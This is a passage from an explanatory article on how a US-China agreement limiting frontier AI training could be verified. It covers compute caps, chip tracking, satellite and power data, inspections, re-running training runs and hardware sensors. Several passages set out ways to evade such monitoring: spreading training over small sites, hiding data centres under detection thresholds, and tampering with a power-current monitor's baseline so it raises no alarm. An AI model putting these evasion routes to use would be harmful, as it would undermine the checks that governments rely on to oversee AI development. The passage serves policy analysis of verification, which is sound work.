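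Trump also complained that the INF Treaty did not cover China, which had built many missiles of the kind the United States had given up. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could come under similar pressure if companies in other countries approached the frontier. The INF Treaty lasted 32 years, but a rival AI developer might catch up in months, so an AI agreement would have much less time to adapt.

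The Iran nuclear deal is the most troubling precedent for Beijing, which helped negotiate it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 because he thought the deal was too weak and too short, and he restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before exceeding them.

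Better inspections of Iran would not have prevented this, because the American president objected to the bargain itself. China would have to consider the same possibility before it gave up a large training run or dismantled any computing capacity. It could reduce the risk by insisting on small steps that each side could reverse. If China and an American company each delayed a model for three months and a later president then ended the arrangement, both countries would have lost only those three months.

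## How compliance could be checked

The chance of detecting a violation, and so the temptation to commit one, depends first on what the other side would have to observe to check each promise. If China and an American company each delayed releasing a model for three months, the US government could easily see whether the Chinese model had been released, but it would struggle to learn whether the developer had spent those months training a larger one.

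### What the other side would have to see

| Promise | Evidence that a country is keeping it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a stated limit | How many AI chips the country has, where they are, and what the large groups of them are computing | Runs in undeclared or scattered data centres |
| A test before release | The results, and proof that the company tested the same model it released | Use of the model inside the company or government before release |
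| A ban on one use, such as attacks on hospitals | Who carried out an attack, and with what model | Preparations, and attacks that nobody can trace |
| Human control of weapons | The software in each weapon, and what its operators did in combat | Almost everything |

Human control of weapons is the hardest of these to observe. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference is in the software. An army could also change the software after the inspectors left. To verify human control, inspectors would need the code and the combat records, from which they could also learn how to defeat the weapon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates the ability to check rules on AI-enabled weapons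 as "very limited" today. After five years of serious effort, it would still be only "limited".

A banned use of AI may cause visible damage even if no one can tell who caused it. Harack and colleagues note that states can develop cyberweapons in secret and often cannot find out who attacked them. An attack may also need so little computing power that monitoring data centres would not detect it.

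A test before release is easier to check, because the release is public. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them and run their own tests, though this does not prove that anyone tested the model beforehand. If the model stays on the company's servers, the testers need access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a British government pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group, in which testers ran safety evaluations confidentially.

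A very large training run is the easiest to detect because it takes so much equipment.

### The size of a large training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so its chips must perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ a second, but in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. At that rate, the company needs roughly 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW), enough to supply more than 35,000 average American homes.

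The imagined cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is ten times higher. To reach it in 90 days, a company would need about 320,000 chips and 450 MW. Reaching it in a year would still take about 80,000 chips. Newer chips each do more work, so specialists often count in "H100-equivalents".

Three developments weaken a limit on training, though these numbers make it look easy to check. The first is better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for five years, a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,800 chips could supply in 90 days. Such a run would not break the cap. If the governments lowered the cap to forbid it, they would have to search for much smaller sites.

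*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to cap training compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's draft has the lowest cap, which a thousand chips could reach in about a month, and it would require monitoring of groups as small as 16 H100s.

Developers can also spread training across several sites. If a company divided its 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each would draw only about 1.4 MW. Slower connections between sites usually waste some computing power, but Harack and colleagues assume the loss could become small, so they would apply the rules to small data centres too.

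Finally, a cap on training does not cover the computing power a company uses to run the finished model. Since 2024, developers have shown that "reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question. A company with a million chips could also run many more copies of a permitted model than a company with a thousand. Further training of an existing model can also add abilities, and MIRI's draft caps that separately at 10²³ FLOP.

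Baker and colleagues conclude that no government could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They think checks could instead give countries time to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If countries needed more time, they could also limit chip manufacturing.

### Finding the chips

A rival would have to check what known data centres are doing and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose whichever route was less likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from known sites but only 20% of hidden sites, the chance of detection would be close to 20%.

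The main methods differ in how ready they are and in what they reveal.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracking sales | Sellers keep records, but the two countries share no register | Who owns how many chips, including military buyers |
| Satellite and power data | Satellites work now; power records need the other country's help | Few from satellites; power records might point to military sites |
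| Inspection of data centres | Familiar from nuclear agreements, but not in use between the two countries for AI | Equipment, site layouts and military work nearby |
| Re-running parts of the training | Pilot projects | Models, training data and methods |
| Devices on or beside chips | Some security features on sale; other devices in laboratories or on paper | Potentially anything the chips compute |
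| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start quickly | Anything employees know |
| Intelligence | In use | Anything spies can reach, and possibly their own sources |

**Counting chips.** *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the plan that much later research builds on. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The plan included tracking every specialised chip from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

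Chips already in use are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 3% of that number.

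Washington is starting to collect more of this information for its own purposes. The November chip rule requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Some senators also want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Beijing would not learn from these measures what American companies own, so an agreement would need a register that both governments could check.

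**Satellite and power data.** A data centre of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, produces so much heat that it usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed the smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a supermarket or a hospital. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

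A site of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly eight years to perform 10²⁷. Breaking the imagined cap within its five years would therefore require a larger site or several small ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, although it would be difficult to hide. The 10 MW figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

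Electricity records can reveal a building that uses the same large amount of power day and night, as a data centre does. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and a foreign government would need the local power company's help to see the records. Neither photographs nor electricity records show whether a data centre's chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

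**Inspections.** Inspectors could compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with a register. If a company had secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could also examine building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities, and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. They could not tell what the machines were computing by looking at them, so they would need other methods for that.

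### Checking what the chips compute

**Re-running parts of the training.** Under Shavit's plan, each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. Inspectors would then choose parts of the run at random, repeat them on a secure computer and see whether they got nearly the same results. They could do this for a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

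Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were. But the same computation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to accept small differences. A developer might also forge a convincing record, and a run it never declared would have no record to check.

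Two companies are trying this. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates the security of the re-running computers as "not on track" and says attempts to defeat the method have not begun. Lucid wants to build a complete system and have paid experts attack it in a working data centre within 18 months. These are the companies' own accounts, but a company looking for support has little reason to exaggerate how far behind the work is.

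**Devices on the chip.** Some AI chips already have "secure boot", which allows only approved system software to run, and "confidential computing", which keeps data unreadable to outsiders during processing and certifies the result. In principle, a chip could use these features to sign a record of everything it did. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions would withstand an attack by a government. Each country would also worry that chips designed by the other had hidden functions. If the hardware had a permanent flaw, replacing four million H100s could cost $120 billion.

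*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

**Devices beside the chip.** Separate sensors avoid some of these problems, and one showed promise in a laboratory test in November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to one H200 chip. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, which were idling and running a finished model, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

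The program did not need examples of cheating. Two earlier tests in 2026 used programs that had learned from such examples. Kimpson reports that these programs recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in the examples.

The November test used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. Kimpson also found that an operator who interfered with the first recordings of permitted work could blind the monitor without setting off an alarm.

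False alarms would also be a problem. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 an hour. The per-chip rate is unreliable, though, because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, since a large run uses thousands of chips together.

Other devices would monitor the data moving between machines. Cankaya and colleagues designed one that makes a "hash", or digital fingerprint, of everything entering and leaving a data centre. The company keeps the data, and inspectors can later demand any part of it and check it against the fingerprint. The device is meant to stop a company from secretly getting the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few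 months.

MIRI has studied several of these approaches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) surveys ways to check compliance with three possible policy goals. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres, and invites specialists to point out mistakes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments with slower connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a large model together than when they run a finished one, so slow connections could hinder training but still allow ordinary use. The experiments support this idea, and Amodo has built a prototype.

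### Employees and spies

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could offer such people regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for evidence of a breach. But a secret project might employ only a few carefully chosen people, and that number would fall further if AI systems did more of the research. Chinese employees would also need convincing assurance that they would not be charged with spying for talking to American inspectors.

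Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission by intercepting messages, breaking into computers and recruiting employees as informants. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But a government may not be able to prove an accusation without revealing its source, and the accused government can call the evidence a fabrication.

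Several imperfect methods can still work well together. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a secret run, together they would have a 78% chance of catching it. That chance would be lower if the same trick could defeat more than one of them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend six layers that rely on different things: features built into chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

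### Inspection without giving away secrets

The methods that reveal the most about a training run are also the most useful to a thief. An American company is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors copy the weights of a model that cost billions to develop. A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

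Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. When an American company trained a model, it would give China only a digital fingerprint of the records of the training run. Later it would send the encrypted records to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that they matched the fingerprint and test whether the run obeyed the rules. China would learn whether the company passed, but would not see the model. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

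Both countries would have to trust the computers in the neutral centre. This is difficult because a chip could contain a hidden circuit that leaks data or falsifies results, and inspectors cannot examine the whole of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues' device avoids part of this problem because it has no processor that both sides must trust. A simple optical splitter sends the company a copy of the outgoing signal, so the company can confirm that inspectors receive only fingerprints. However, somebody would still have to examine the data behind the fingerprints on a secure computer.

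Governments could also limit what inspections reveal. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, and suggest a delay between the work and its inspection could ease security concerns. The delay would have to be short enough for the other side to respond to a breach. Separating military from civilian computing would be expensive where armed forces rent space in commercial data centres. Even a perfect neutral centre would not hide how many chips each country had.

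Checking a less ambitious promise would require companies to reveal less. Inspectors checking a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP might mostly need to know where the large groups of chips were and whether they were working together, but to check what data a company had used to train a model, they would need access to its most valuable records.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues say that countries could already check a promise to share knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender accepts that the other side might misuse that knowledge. They judge that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Sensors and network devices might take several months of concentrated work to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to become common.

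Baker and colleagues are more cautious, though the two assessments are compatible. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but expect that a party that wanted to cheat could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Both studies date from July 2025. The 2026 experiments have tested parts of the system but have not shown that a complete one can withstand a government determined to defeat it.

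Some of the preparation could involve both countries. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which argues that the two countries could cooperate on a wider range of risks if they were able to check commitments.

If serious work on verification began only when Trump and Xi signed a five-year cap, the cap might expire before inspectors could reliably see what the chips were computing. Until then, the countries would have to rely mainly on chip records, satellites, employees and spies. These sources have a reasonable chance of exposing a run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, but a much smaller chance of exposing one spread over dozens of ordinary buildings.
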